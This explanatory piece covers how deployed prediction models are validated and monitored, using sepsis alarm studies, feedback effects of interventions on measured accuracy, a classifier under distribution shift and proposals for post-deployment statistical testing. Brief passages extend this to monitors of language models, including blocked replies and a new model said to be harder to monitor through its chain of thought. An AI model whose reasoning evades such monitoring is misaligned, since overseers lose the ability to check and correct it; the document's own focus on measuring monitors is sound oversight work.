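In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alarm threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

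| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Precision | Detection rate if excluded cases count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% | 48% |

The last column matters because the analysis left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Epic advises against using the second version's scores for them, so a hospital that relied on the alarm would have had no usable warning.

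At Michigan, the false-alarm rate was 17% in both studies, while the detection rate rose from 33% to 60%, or to 42% with the excluded cases included. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The later study allows a better one because it also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second version did better at all four. The health records therefore contained information about sepsis that the first version did not use.

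In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They recorded its scores for 198,494 hospital visits in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used in training, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases and raised false alarms on 19% of visits without sepsis. It flagged about 21% of all visits, and flagging the same share at random would have caught about 21% of cases.

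These AUROCs are high partly because the visits included many patients who were well enough to go home. About 68% of visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission, and fewer than 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The same effect may explain some of the differences between the four health systems in the table. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth but about a day at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues suggest that the systems also differ because sepsis acquired outside hospital is easier to predict and was more common at Emory and MetroHealth.

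Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each week and found no drift over five and a half months. The error rates at a fixed threshold could still have changed while the AUROC stayed steady.

### One score per patient or one per prediction

An alarm that updates every 15 minutes can look much better when evaluated per patient than per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods at three hospitals near Boston, using a copy of the second version that Epic had not tuned to the hospitals' patients. Clinicians again could not see the scores.

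The per-patient analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The other analysis used the highest score of the past two hours, at each hour after arrival, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Its result was the average of the hourly AUROCs.

| Analysis | AUROC | Precision at a threshold of 25 |
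|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% |
| Per prediction, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alarm | 0.53 | not reported here |

Comparing patients at the same hour probably explains some of the drop. Nearly three quarters of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and high scores were also most common at the start of a stay. A score that was merely higher for new arrivals would therefore predict sepsis fairly well across all hours, but not within any single hour. The other two validations evaluated each prediction over the next four or eight hours and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Local tuning may also have helped there.

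Tuttle and colleagues describe the muted alarm as essentially no better than random chance. They suggest that early alarms silence later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. However, clinicians who received the early alarm have already been warned. If the analysis counts the silent hours after it as misses, it understates how much information the alarm gives them overall.

### When alarms change the outcome

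Acting on an alarm can change the records later used to judge it. Feng and colleagues study this problem for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can offer high-risk patients an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return and make a correct alarm look false.

In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without follow-up, 400 of the flagged patients and 300 of the others would return. Follow-up prevents half the returns among flagged patients.

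| | Nobody gets follow-up | All flagged patients get follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Returns among 1,000 flagged patients | 400 | 200 |
| Returns among 9,000 other patients | 300 | 300 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent detection rate | 57% | 40% |

The model has not changed, but the apparent precision of its alarms has halved because follow-up prevented half of the returns among flagged patients. If follow-up prevented all of those returns, apparent precision and sensitivity would both fall to zero.

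An alarm can also inflate its measured accuracy by influencing the diagnoses it is judged against. The 2026 validation at four health systems counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders and so turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but note that the overall share of sepsis cases did not change after the new version went live, and that the hospitals had already been using the older alarm. The unchanged share is weak evidence, because alarms could change which patients received the diagnosis without changing how many did. Only the second version's alarms reached clinicians during the study, so any such effect would also favour it over the first. But the evaluations with hidden scores gave per-patient AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89 for similar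 definitions, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems. The inflation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

One remedy is to randomize some decisions. If the hospital randomly withholds follow-up from 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, about 40 of them will return, and counting each one ten times recovers the true precision of 40%. Follow-up would have prevented about 20 of those returns. Feng and colleagues also consider using clinicians' ordinary decisions and estimating each patient's probability of receiving follow-up. This requires records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. It also requires that some flagged patients go without follow-up, which becomes less likely as clinicians come to trust an accurate model.

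A study tested six alarms that correct for treatment decisions, and a naive one that does not, on simulated patients whose risk suddenly rose. The naive alarm was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because apparent precision had already fallen when clinicians started using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. The most sensitive of the corrected alarms looked for groups of patients for whom the model was overconfident. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up, the less common option. Because the patients were simulated, the results do not show how large the bias is in real hospitals.

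When a monitor blocks a language model's reply, reviewers can still read the reply and judge whether the text was harmful. But if a failure is defined as harm that a user later causes, they cannot observe whether the blocked reply would have led to it.

### A classifier re-measured after 34 months

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained classifiers to recognise places in a historic silver mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. The true label is where the person is standing, which does not depend on the model. These classifiers are not failure monitors, but the later measurements show how a change in the available classes alters what counts as chance performance.

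The classifiers distinguished 95 classes, most of which combined a numbered marker with a walking direction. After 34 months, the researchers returned with a newer phone and tested the unchanged classifiers. In the results below, the phone was carried by someone whose recordings were not used in training. The researchers could enter only part of the mine, so 53 of the 95 classes could no longer occur. A classifier that guessed uniformly at random among all 95 would output one of these absent classes 55.8% of the time (53/95).

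Platte and colleagues compared eight ways of representing the sensor data, one of which had failed to learn the task even in the original tests. For the other seven, the typical share of predictions that named an absent class ranged from 9.5% to 43%. All seven did better than guessing, but two exceeded the researchers' limit of 27.9%, half the chance rate.

The main measure was precision for each class, averaged over the classes. The table gives typical results for the best representation.

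| Data | Classes in the average | Precision | Precision at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 95 | 0.656 | 0.011 |
| After 34 months | 95 | 0.187 | 0.011 |
| After 34 months | 42 still present | 0.422 | 0.024 |

Half of the measured 47-point drop in precision arises because each absent class counts as zero. The other half, about 23 points, may come from the new phone, the new person, changes in the magnetic field or errors in the labels. The original markers were gone, so the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. Counting a neighbouring place as correct raises precision to 0.636, but they estimate that guessing would produce about half of that gain.

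Leaving out the absent classes when measuring precision can also hide errors. One representation had a precision of 0.355 on the classes still present, similar to several others, but 41% of its predictions named absent classes. Only 23% of its predictions were correct, compared with 31% for two representations with slightly lower precision. A monitor that sorts failures into types needs to be checked for the same problem if an update makes some types impossible.

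Tests on the original recordings had shown little sign of the decline. When training and test data came from the same recordings, the median precision of 112 configurations was 0.992, because many test samples overlapped almost completely with training samples. The median was 0.797 with a phone that was not in the training data and 0.532 with a person who was not. The later test covered only two walks, about 20 minutes of data, and cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of the phone and the person.

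### New versions and routine testing

Retraining a classifier can change its performance even if the data and settings stay the same. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times. In 34 runs (44%), the classifier ended up predicting a single class and scored below the chance level of 0.011. The other 43 runs had precisions between 0.07 and 0.75. The average was 0.325, far above chance despite the failed runs. Platte and colleagues therefore judge a configuration by the level that 95% of its runs exceed rather than by its average.

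Replacing the monitored model can change the distributions that a monitor was calibrated on. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its new model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Before switching models, an operator can run the new version in the background on current traffic and measure the monitor's error rates. Replacing the monitor itself also requires a new threshold. The first sepsis model used a threshold of 6 in the Michigan study, while the second needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch 60% of cases.

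*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to the paper, clinicians usually check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a decline only after patients have been harmed.

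Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of statistical tests with stated error rates. The first tests check for a change in the inputs or in the link between inputs and correct answers. If they find one, the next test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the operator chose in advance. The last step identifies the patients most affected, so the operator can collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. The proposal covers models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores, but not language models.

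The tests of performance and of the link between inputs and answers both need labels giving the correct answers, and Dolin and colleagues describe the shortage of these labels as an open problem. The shortage is severe for rare failures. An operator who knows that a monitor used to catch 60% of failures needs about 150 confirmed failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If one interaction in 1,000 is a failure, the operator would have to label a simple random sample of about 150,000 interactions to find that many.
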